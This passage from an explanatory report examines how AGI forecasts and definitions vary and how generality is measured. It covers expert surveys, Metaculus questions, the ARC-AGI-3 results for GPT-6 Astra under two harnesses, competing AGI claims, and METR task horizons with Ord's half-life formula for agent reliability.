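He recommends combining the answers about tasks and jobs, which, with his other changes to the method, gives even odds by 2073. He argues that if AI Impacts publishes two dates, readers can choose whichever suits them. Of 20 papers that cited the survey, six gave only the earlier HLMI date, one gave both dates, and none gave only the date for full automation. Most readers therefore see the earlier date. However, the combined date of 2073 is meaningful only if both groups were forecasting the same event.

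### Asking for a year or for a probability

Half of the respondents named the years by which high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the probability that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. The two forms produce different forecasts, although they should produce the same one.

In the raw answers that Adamczewski tabulates, researchers asked to name the year when the odds would be even gave a median answer of 20 years. Those asked for a probability put the chance within 20 years at only 30%, and reached 50% at 40 years. Grace and colleagues find a similar difference after fitting their curves, with even odds at 17 years for the first group and 34 for the second. For the full automation of labour, the median answer was even odds in 70 years when researchers named a year, but only a 10% chance within 50 years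 when they estimated a probability.

An interviewer who asks "When will we have AGI?" is likely to hear an earlier date than one who asks "How likely is AGI by 2031?" The median researcher who named years gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 10% chance within five years, while the median researcher who estimated probabilities gave it a 10% chance within ten.

Even researchers who answered the same question in the same form disagreed widely. Among those who named a year by which HLMI had a 50% chance of arriving, about 15% said seven years or less and about 15% said 50 years or more. Forecasts also varied with respondents' backgrounds, for reasons nobody has established. In the 2016 round, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) found that Asian respondents expected HLMI in 30 years and North Americans in 74.

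### How the medians have moved

In a 1972 survey reported by the British AI researcher Donald Michie, fewer than half of the respondents expected adult human-level machines to take more than 50 years. If the rest expected them sooner, the median forecast was 2022 or earlier. In 2016 the forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 2061, at least 39 years later. But HLMI means machines that beat people at every task, which is a higher target than adult human level. We can't tell from the surveys how much of the shift came from the change of target.

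AI Impacts has changed its wording much less. It published its fourth round in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, using answers from December 2024. The new dates that complete the table come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

| Year of survey | Even odds of HLMI | Even odds of full automation of labour | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
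| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Published figures for the same round vary slightly. For example, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) gives 2058 for HLMI in the 2016 survey, not 2061.

Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for HLMI moved one year earlier, while the date for full automation moved 28 years later. A sceptic who says AGI keeps receding and an optimist who disagrees could each cite one of these results as proof. Both dates have moved much earlier since 2022. The 2022 forecast put HLMI 38 years away, and the 2024 forecast put it 18 years away.

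This is good evidence that opinion has changed, because the definitions stayed the same. Grace and colleagues invited researchers from more conferences in 2023, but those from the original two gave very similar answers. However, according to Portfolio, only 10% of the researchers invited to the latest round took part, and the sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these conferences. The answers were also 21 months old when AI Impacts released them.

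### Two Metaculus questions and a panel

Metaculus users try to avoid arguments over definitions by forecasting when AI will pass specific tests. In July 2026, they forecast the first "weakly general" AI for August 2028 and the first "general" AI for October 2032. Each question requires a single system to pass four tests. The table summarises the tests and shows why none is a reliable sign of generality.

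| Question | Test | How a narrow system could pass | How a general system could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general | Convince judges in a typed conversation that it is human | Its builders trained it to dodge hard questions | It admits to being a machine |
| Weakly general | Score 90% on puzzles about what a pronoun refers to | It practised on thousands of similar puzzles | It reads ambiguous sentences differently from the puzzle writers |
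| Weakly general | Match the top quarter of students in the maths part of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten such exams | It can read exam pages and solve school maths, but nothing else | It learned from the whole web, which contains far more than ten |
| Weakly general | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge within 100 hours of play | Its builders designed it to explore games | It reasons well but reacts too slowly |
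| General | Pass as human for two hours, using text, images and sound, with judges who try to expose it | It imitates conversation but can't do people's work | It answers too quickly or knows too much |
| General | Assemble a detailed model car from instructions | Its builders trained it on model kits | It understands the instructions but has a clumsy robot hand |
| General | Average 90% on exam questions in 57 subjects, with at least 75% in each | It memorised the answers | The official answers contain mistakes |
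| General | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt | It can only write programs | It has a good doctor's abilities but can't program |

In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema and colleagues (2024) checked a sample of questions from the 57-subject exam and found errors, including wrong official answers, in 57% of the sampled virology questions. A system that knew virology perfectly could therefore score below 75% and fail.

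Metaculus makes the combination harder to pass by requiring a unified system rather than four separate programs bundled together. The system must be able to explain its answer to an exam question, for example, or describe what it sees in the game. But a company could still train one system specifically for all four tests, and passing them would not show that it could do work it had not been prepared for.

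Sarma and colleagues think such criteria probably make Metaculus dates earlier than survey dates, because a specific target is easier to reach than a broad one. But the criteria can also make the dates later. One system has to pass every test, so the hardest or most obscure test can delay the result, and an AI company has little commercial reason to try its best model on a video game from 1984.

The platform's forecasts have moved even more than those in the surveys. According to Sarma and colleagues, its median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Grace and colleagues put the date at 2039 in the 2023 forecast and 2031 in the 2025 forecast, so most of the change came before 2025, and the date has since moved slightly later.

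The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys a panel of experts, relies on people instead of tests to judge whether AGI has arrived. It defines AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives a median date of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, who have excellent records on earlier questions. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100.

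The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If there is an 80% chance of AGI this century, and an even chance that it comes by 2050 if it comes at all, the overall chance by 2050 is 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8), some time after 2050. This is approximate because it combines medians from two questions, but "experts expect AGI by 2050" clearly overstates their forecast.

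The institute's target seems easier than HLMI because it leaves out physical work, yet the institute's experts gave a later date than the researchers in AI Impacts' latest survey. So different definitions can't explain all of the disagreement. The two groups also consisted of different people and answered in different ways.

### How vagueness protects a claim

When a target is vague, its supporters can declare success early. In June 2014 the University of Reading announced that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test, after it convinced a third of the judges in five-minute typed conversations. The program posed as a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine, which gave it an excuse for poor English and gaps in its knowledge. The organisers took their pass mark of 30% from a 1950 paper by Alan Turing, but Turing gave that figure as a forecast of how well computers would do in about fifty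 years, not as a standard for intelligence. Legg's doubts about Brockman's announcement in September 2026 were similar.

Critics can use vagueness to raise the standard after a success. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that any program that could beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might get bored with the game and prefer to discuss poetry. In February 1996 Deep Blue won a game against Kasparov, though it lost the match. Hofstadter told The New York Times that he used to think chess required thought and now realised it didn't.

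He had a good reason to change his mind. Deep Blue could only play chess, so it refuted his assumption that chess at that level required general intelligence. Dropping a test that a narrow system has passed is reasonable, but a critic who keeps replacing tests and never says what result would be enough is evading the question.

Researchers given the same written definition of AGI can still disagree about whether it exists. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers, defining AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it trained on. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five. In total, 66% thought AGI already existed or would within five years,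 although 52.4% of all the researchers thought it required a fundamental breakthrough. The poll is too small to represent the field, but its respondents disagreed even though they could try the same products, perhaps because they had different ideas of "a wide range".

### Feasible, in use, and visible in the economy

Even with an exact definition, a date could refer to capability, use or social effects. In a survey covering 39 shorter-term tasks, such as folding laundry, Grace and colleagues counted a task as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories would need less than a year to get AI to do it, if it chose to. A task could therefore count as feasible before anyone had built a system to do it.

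Careful readers can still confuse feasibility with adoption. The largely machine-drafted review by Sarma and colleagues gives the right dates but misdescribes the events they refer to. It says the full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability, but respondents were told to consider "feasibility, not adoption", so 2116 is not a forecast of when machines will actually hold every job. The review also describes HLMI as AI that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. That wording comes from an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom and sets a much lower bar than the later survey's standard of doing every task better and more cheaply.

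The time between a system becoming capable and people using it can vary greatly. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its release, as Sarma and colleagues note, but law, regulation or a company's own strategy could keep a more capable system inside the laboratory for some time. Having many users also doesn't mean employers have reorganised their work around the system, as radiology illustrates.

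Some forecasters predict "transformative AI", which the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky defined in 2016 as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Others measure it as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. Grace and colleagues point out that AI could transform the economy without being general. A group of narrow systems might do so by automating a few very valuable kinds of work, and the effects on society would then come before AGI, which might never arrive.

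The date that matters depends on the decision. Sarma and colleagues argue that safety and security measures should be based on capability, because a dangerous system can do harm before many people use it, while governments can base labour and education policy on observed economic effects. If a five-year claim about capability is credible, a safety regulator has reason to prepare now. A student choosing a career also needs a forecast of how quickly employers will adopt the technology and which parts of the job will remain.

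## Measuring how general a system is

A definition of AGI can settle an argument only if someone can check whether a system meets it. In September 2026, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia both said that AGI was here, pointing to GPT-6 Astra. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), a comparison published by the AGI Society, an association of AGI researchers, notes that neither man gave a definition or a test, and that no test of AGI is generally accepted. Researchers have several partial measures of generality. None can settle the matter alone, but they can help people decide what to ask when a company says its system can do almost anything.

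### A score over every task a computer can simulate

In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, his doctoral supervisor, published a formula for what they called universal intelligence. They imagined an agent that acts in an environment, observes the results and receives rewards. The environment could be a maze, a card game or a stock market, as long as a computer program could simulate it. The agent's score is:

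Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V is the agent's expected total reward there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K measures the environment's complexity as the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. The sum covers every environment that a program can simulate. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one that takes 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024 and one that takes 30 bits has about a billionth.

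A program that can only play chess scores almost zero, because chess is one environment among infinitely many and its rules take thousands of bits to write down. To score well, an agent has to succeed in many environments without knowing in advance which one it is in. Its builders can't raise the score by picking convenient tasks, because the formula includes every task.

Nobody can calculate the score, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment. Researchers have to approximate it, as Legg and Joel Veness did in 2011 by testing simple agents on randomly generated short programs. The length of a program also depends on the programming language, and in 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that a contrived enough choice of language can put a mediocre agent near the top of the scale. The score also weights environments by simplicity rather than usefulness, so tax law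 counts for far less than noughts and crosses, which is much simpler.

### Skill and the cost of acquiring it

François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it by supplying enough training data or by building in the knowledge themselves. He proposed measuring skill-acquisition efficiency, which is how much skill a system gains relative to its prior knowledge and experience. Roughly, his formula rates each task by how much it differs from what the system has already encountered, divides that by the system's prior knowledge plus its experience, and averages the results over a stated range of tasks.

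Suppose two programs reach the same standard at a new card game, one after 50 hands and the other after 5 million. They would score equally on an ordinary benchmark, but the quick learner would score far higher on Chollet's measure, unless its builders had given it the strategy beforehand.

That exception is hard to check in a language model, because nobody knows how to measure the prior knowledge of a system that has trained on much of the web. Chollet designed his ARC-AGI tests to limit the advantage of prior knowledge by using puzzles that require only very basic knowledge, such as that objects persist and can collide. But developers can generate millions of similar puzzles and train on them. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the technical paper on the latest version of the test, says this has probably happened with the two earlier versions, whether or not developers intended it. When Google's Gemini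 3 worked on one of the older puzzles, its reasoning used the test's code for colours, in which 3 means green and 6 means magenta, although the code was not in its instructions.

### A grid and a profile

In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris, Legg and other researchers at Google DeepMind published *Levels of AGI*, which treats performance and breadth as separate dimensions. A system counts as general if it handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The table lists the levels with some of the researchers' examples from 2023.

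| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | SHRDLU | ChatGPT |
| Competent | At least the median skilled adult | Siri | None yet |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | None yet |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None yet |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None yet |

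The grid shows why AlphaFold isn't evidence of AGI. AlphaFold is at the top of the narrow column, and improving it further would not move it into the general one. But a system in the general column has to reach a given level on "most" tasks, and the grid doesn't list the tasks. Two people can therefore put the same chatbot in different rows, just as they can disagree about whether it meets the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter.

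Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) specify the tasks in *A Definition of AGI*. They start from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed by studying which test results rise and fall together. They divide cognition into ten domains worth 10 points each, and adapt the kinds of test that psychologists use on people. A score of 100 means AGI, defined as a system that matches a well-educated adult. They graded two models on this scale.

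| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

A five-year forecast based on the total scores assumes progress in domains where GPT-5 showed no improvement over GPT-4. GPT-5 came out about two and a half years after GPT-4 and scored 30 points more, so at the same rate a model would reach 100 around 2029. But the two models scored the same for storing memories, retrieving them and speed, which account for 23 of the 43 points that GPT-5 still lacked.

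Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their own total score can mislead. A system could score 90 and still be unable to form a lasting memory, so they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores. They also describe "capability contortions", in which a strength hides a weakness. For example, a model with a very large working memory can appear to remember a project by rereading all of it every time it starts work.

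The score also has a ceiling. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so later AI systems cannot gain more points by making mathematical discoveries. This is appropriate if the target is a well-educated adult, but it means the most publicised AI results since 2025 hardly affect the score.

Graders still have a lot of discretion. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a critique of several definitions of AGI, observes that the psychological theory fixes the domains but not their weights, how to combine them, or when a machine may use memory. The rules on memory matter for Astra, which can keep notes and search its earlier work when it works in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. A grader who accepts such notes as long-term memory would award points that a stricter grader would withhold.

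### Mature when narrow, unproven when broad

NASA's readiness levels run from basic research at level 1 to proven use at level 9, but they don't measure breadth separately. In *AI Watch*, a report for the European Commission, Martínez-Plumed, Gómez and Hernández-Orallo (2020) added this measure by charting readiness against generality, the ability to work across many domains and tasks. For each of twelve technologies, including machine translation, face recognition and self-driving cars, they defined several steps from narrow to broad and estimated the readiness level at each step.

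The curves fall as generality increases. In the second edition of *AI Watch*, Martínez-Plumed, Caballero and colleagues (2022) found that specialised technologies could reach high readiness levels while more general versions could not. A fairly flat curve suggests that engineers can broaden the technology without much loss, and a steep drop shows where the hard problem lies.

A driverless taxi service that carries paying passengers in a few mapped districts, for example, is at level 9 for those streets. A car that can cope with any road in any weather, which is the test LeCun put to Musk, is at a much lower level, although it may use the same sensors and much of the same software. Translation had a similar curve in 1977, when METEO was translating weather bulletins every day but no system could reliably translate whatever text it was given. So a technology can be a finished product for a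 narrow job while it is still a proof of concept for a broader one.

*RAIL* (2026) describes an automatic method for assigning readiness levels to AI systems. It treats a statement of readiness as ill-defined until someone specifies the scope of the capability. When a description fits two neighbouring levels, the method assigns the lower one.

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues judged the levels in the charts from published literature and had a panel of specialists check them, but did not test the systems. They also defined the steps separately for each technology, so the third steps for translation and driving aren't equally broad in any measurable sense. Their 2022 finding predates ChatGPT, and the levels they assigned are now more out of date than their method.

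### Four questions about a result

These measures suggest four questions about any claim that a system is general:

1. **Who chose the tasks?** Legg and Hutter avoid selection by including every task. A real test has to select, so the choice should belong to someone other than the builders, who should not see the tasks in advance.
2. **Is it one system throughout?** The agent in Legg and Hutter's formula stays the same across the whole sum. A company that reports the best results of several models has described a range of products.
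3. **How much task-specific help did it get?** Help can take the form of hints in the instructions, tools made for the task, or training on close copies of it.
4. **What does a new task cost it to learn?** The cost may be in examples, attempts, money or engineers' time.

The Georgetown-IBM translation program of 1954 does badly on three of the four measures. Its builders chose the sentences it would translate and fitted the glossary to them, and a linguist would have had to write more rules for each new construction. It was one system throughout, but that is easy for a program with a single job.

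### What Brockman and Huang said

Brockman was more careful than the headlines suggested. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that on 3 September he told journalists he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. He thought that in a few years people might date AGI's creation to about that time, and perhaps to Astra.

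Huang made no such reservation. According to TNW's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), he announced the arrival of AGI in a post on X on 6 September and promised 400,000 more of the chips that Nvidia sells. It was the second time that year he had announced AGI, according to TechSpot (2026). The first time, he cited the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw.

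Nvidia and OpenAI define AGI differently. Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* reports that Huang and Nvidia have defined it as a system that can pass professional certifications and standardised tests in many fields with top marks. The definition in OpenAI's charter concerns work. A model could meet Nvidia's definition and still fall far short of OpenAI's, because an exam lasts a few hours and supplies all the questions.

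### How ARC-AGI-3 works

The most relevant independent evidence about Astra comes from ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize, the foundation that runs Chollet's tests, released in March 2026. It consists of new, simple video games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or select a cell. The games have no instructions, so the player has to work out what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win. Each new level adds difficulties.

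ARC Prize published 25 games as a demonstration and held back 110, half of which it uses to test commercial models. The hidden games are harder, and ARC Prize made them different from the public ones so that practicing on the public games would help less.

The score measures efficiency. For each level, ARC Prize divides the number of actions a typical successful person took by the number the AI took, and squares the result. An AI that needs twice as many actions as the person gets 25% for that level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which add up to 15. An AI that matches the person's number of actions on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%, while one that finishes all five levels with twice as many actions scores 25%.

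ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the ARC-AGI-3 games, meaning that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game finished it. A typical person would not necessarily finish them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

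Counting actions is a good measure of how much experience a player needs, but it doesn't measure how much the player thinks. A model can reason at enormous length before each move without losing points.

When the test came out, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Less than six months later, Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness.

### One model, two harnesses

A harness is the software around a model that manages its memory, tools and attempts. Before the launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tested them on the others. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game, but in another game the model scored 0% with or without it. Because the harness helped with only some kinds of game, ARC Prize decided to use a minimal set-up for its official scores.

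OpenAI objected in July 2026 that the minimal set-up was distorting the results. The software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, leaving the model with only a list of moves and some brief notes. It also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products, one that keeps the reasoning and one that summarises a long history instead of cutting it off. The score of GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games.

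ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* therefore reports two sets of results on the hidden games. One comes from the standard harness, in which the model carries forward any notes it writes, and the other from the provider adapter, which uses OpenAI's settings for reasoning and summaries. The table shows results for four of the six reasoning-effort levels ARC Prize tried, with the cost of each run rounded to the nearest hundred dollars.

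| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

Astra did better at its lowest setting with the adapter than at its highest setting without it. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points to this comparison and concludes that the 99.9% came from an assembled system, not the model alone.

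The conclusion is correct, but it doesn't make the score a trick. The adapter contains nothing specific to these games. It preserves the model's train of thought, which a human player does without help. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports researchers' warnings that Astra's record scores depend on "heavy prompt optimization". That doesn't describe this harness, and TNW confirms that any developer can use the same settings. The 99.9% score therefore doesn't seem to depend much on task-specific help.

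Astra's 99.9% is the wrong number for comparing models, though. OpenAI's launch table put it beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which came from the standard harness. With that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still eight times its predecessor's score. TNW also reports that Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2%, cleared every level with a harness Nvidia built. Astra may therefore be less exceptional than its 99.9% suggests, although a model can clear a level inefficiently.

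People outside OpenAI can't inspect Astra's training data, so they can't tell how new the hidden games were to the model. Astra is unlikely to have memorised them, although ARC Prize acknowledges in *ARC-AGI-3* a small risk that games leak when it tests commercial models. Astra could also have practised on thousands of generated games in the same style.

### Astra beyond the games

ARC Prize chose the games, but OpenAI chose most of the other tests in its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. Astra's scores vary widely. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems; 72.6% on a test of operating a computer; and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions, it scored 57.2%, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65%.

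These percentages don't show where Astra is strong or weak, because the tests differ in difficulty. Hardly any mathematician could match Astra on FrontierMath, and no single person could answer 57% of Humanity's Last Exam. A score of 41.4% on AutomationBench would be impressive if skilled office workers scored 30% but poor if they scored 95%, and OpenAI's table doesn't include human scores.

A better sign of unevenness comes from two versions of one test. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, and Astra scored 100%. OpenAI worried that models might have seen these older flaws in training, so it built a version from flaws of the previous three months, on which Astra scored 39.0%. The newer flaws may be harder, so familiarity may not explain the whole drop. But Astra's predecessor fell even further, from 78.5% to 5.5%, which suggests that the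 original scores overstated both models' ability.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, also found mixed results. According to TNW, Astra equalled its predecessor on the company's overall index. Astra invented answers much less often and did better on long office tasks, but it did worse on banking support, scientific programming and a set of economically weighted tasks. Artificial Analysis replaced that version of the index with a harder one the next day, so the overall result applies only to the older tasks.

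These results also may not belong to one system. OpenAI reports the best score at any level of reasoning effort, so different rows of its table can describe different settings. It ran ExploitBench without the safeguards that customers get, and the public version of Astra refuses advanced requests of that kind. In the same week, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. The AGI Society points out that a more capable internal model produced the proof, while Astra helped put it into a form that software could check. So although the announcement is evidence of what OpenAI can build, it isn't evidence that Astra is an AGI.

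How efficiently a system learns a new task depends on how efficiency is measured. With the provider adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. By the measure that Chollet's foundation, ARC Prize, had chosen in advance, Astra learned faster than people. The foundation admits that it had expected efficiency to keep distinguishing humans from AI.

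People were much cheaper. The best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while human testers received about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 if they finished it. The testers also kept what they had learned, whereas Astra's notes and summaries don't change the underlying model. Unless someone supplies those notes again, Astra starts the same game as a beginner the next time it plays.

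### Has the threshold been met?

ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. Before any model came close to a perfect score, it warned that such a score would not prove AGI, because the games are small and self-contained, with fixed rules and definite goals. Its judgement is credible because it would gain a great deal of attention by announcing that Astra is AGI.

The AGI Society set Astra's results against tests researchers had proposed over several decades. These include the coffee test, in which a machine must make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, and Nils Nilsson's employment test, in which it must do the jobs people are paid to do. The Society found evidence on several dimensions of intelligence, but nobody had tested Astra directly on others. Even for Turing's imitation game, the only evidence it found came from earlier GPT models.

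Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes Gary Marcus's objection that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus accused Huang of trying to settle a scientific question "by corporate fiat". He also referred to ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, had drawn up for a bet in 2024. They agreed that success at eight or more would be strong evidence of generality.

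The tasks range from following the plot of a new film and learning almost any new video game within hours to writing 10,000 lines of reliable code for a customer who can't program. Three of them are writing a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, writing a screenplay worthy of an Oscar, and making a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. A system that did all the others would complete only seven tasks, so it would also need to complete at least one of those three.

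Forrester, a consulting firm, complains that several of these tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. The complaint is fair if AGI means matching an ordinary educated adult, who could do none of the three. Hendrycks, Marcus and colleagues use that standard in their paper. But Marcus's objection to Huang doesn't depend on the list, because anyone who announces that AGI has arrived should say what would have shown that it had not.

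The best case for the other side begins with a comment published in *Nature* in February 2026, before Astra, which argued that AI had already reached the human level. The blogger treeofwoe quotes it at length in *Well, That Happened Fast*. The comment defines general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, and assumes that people have it, as it suggests Turing would have. It concludes that by reasonable standards the problem of creating AGI "has been solved".

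No person can do everything. A good lawyer may be hopeless at physics, and we still call her intelligence general. A critic who accepts that gap in her needs a reason to disqualify a machine for similar gaps when it can do competent work in both fields.

Astra's results strengthen the case because they answer the old objection that language models only recombine what they have read. The games have no text to recall, and Astra still worked out the rules. Even in the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, above OpenAI's estimate of 48% for the average human tester, although Astra was playing the harder, hidden games. The comparison comes from an interested party and mixes two sets of games, but it makes it hard to argue that Astra can't learn anything new.

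How far the evidence goes depends on the definition.

| Definition | Evidence from Astra |
|---|---|
| Nvidia: top marks in professional exams across many fields | Probably met, perhaps by earlier models too |
| General-purpose system: one system, a wide range of tasks, some of them unprepared | A good case for work on a computer, with doubts about training on similar tasks |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: a well-educated adult in all ten domains | No published score; long-term memory is the likeliest failure |
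| OpenAI's charter: autonomous, and better than people at most valuable work | Not shown, since the main tests of office work lack a human comparison |
| Hassabis: the full range of the brain, including new physics and athletic skill | Not met |

Huang's statement may therefore be true by his own company's definition, but Brockman's is not yet true by the definition in OpenAI's charter. On a readiness chart, Astra would rate at or near level 9 for everyday programming. It would rate much lower for taking over an unfamiliar job from start to finish, where its success rate on long tasks matters as much as the range of tasks it can do.

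The weakest point in the Nature comment's argument is the comparison with individual people. The lawyer who is hopeless at physics could study it for several years and become a physicist, building on each month's work in the next. Her intelligence is general far more because of what she could learn than because of what she can already do. Astra learned each small game in a single sitting, but nobody has yet shown it learning a profession that its training left out.

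## Reliability, and work nobody prepared for the system

One success is enough for a proof of concept, but an employer who gives a job to an AI system needs to know how often the system will succeed. A system that completes an unfamiliar job once may fail at the same job the next time. Longer jobs offer more chances to fail, so a system that is dependable for a few minutes of work can be nearly useless for a job that takes a week.

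### The arithmetic of long jobs

Suppose a job has 100 steps and a mistake at any of them ruins the result. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and the steps are independent, its chance of finishing the job correctly is 0.99 to the hundredth power, or 37%. If it gets each step right 99.9% of the time, the chance is 90%.

Someone who watched the agent do a few steps would hardly notice the difference between 99% and 99.9% reliability per step. Over the whole job, that difference separates an agent that usually fails from one that usually succeeds, which is one reason a product can seem to become useful suddenly. But on a job of 1,000 steps, even the better agent succeeds only 37% of the time.

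Agents can also repair their mistakes. If an agent makes an error on 1% of steps but corrects nine in ten of those errors, only 0.1% of steps leave an uncorrected error, and its chance of success is again 90%. How easily an agent can catch and correct its errors depends on the work. A programming agent can run its program and see an error message within seconds, while an agent that plans a marketing campaign may see no sign of a mistake for months.

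### A half-life for AI agents

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives them software tasks that take skilled people from one second to more than 20 hours. It fits a curve to each system's results to estimate the task horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the system completes at a stated success rate. The horizon describes task difficulty. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that an agent with a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for two hours, and that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

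The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, noticed that a very simple formula fitted METR's early results about as well as METR's own curve. If an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time, its probability of completing a task of length t is:

P(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Here h is the 50% task horizon, which works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. An agent with a one-hour horizon completes half of all one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. Likewise, an agent with a one-day horizon can't simply do a day's work twice to produce two days' work, because it has only a 25% chance of getting through both days.

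The horizon at any other success rate p is h × log₂(1/p). So an agent with a one-hour horizon at 50% success would be 80% reliable on tasks of about 19 minutes, 90% reliable on tasks of about 9 minutes, and 99% reliable only on tasks of about 52 seconds.

These ratios imply a delay between the first successes and dependable work. In METR's original data, horizons doubled about every seven months. Ord calculated that at that pace, the 99% horizon would reach any given length roughly four years after the 50% horizon did. In a January update, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, which would shorten the delay to a little over two years. A forecaster who uses the 50% curve to predict that AI will soon do week-long projects may be right about the date of the first successes but years too early for anyone who needs 99% reliability.

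### How well the formula fits

The table compares the formula with METR's estimates for three models from Anthropic.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon from the formula | METR's 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5, on the original suite of tasks | 4 hours 49 minutes | 93 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | At least 16 hours | At least 5 hours 9 minutes | 3 hours 6 minutes |

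The formula's prediction is close for the oldest model, but for Opus 4.5 it is more than three times the actual 80% horizon. The gap is smaller for Mythos Preview, but it would widen if the true 50% horizon were longer than 16 hours. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), had already found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, while the formula predicts they are about three times shorter.

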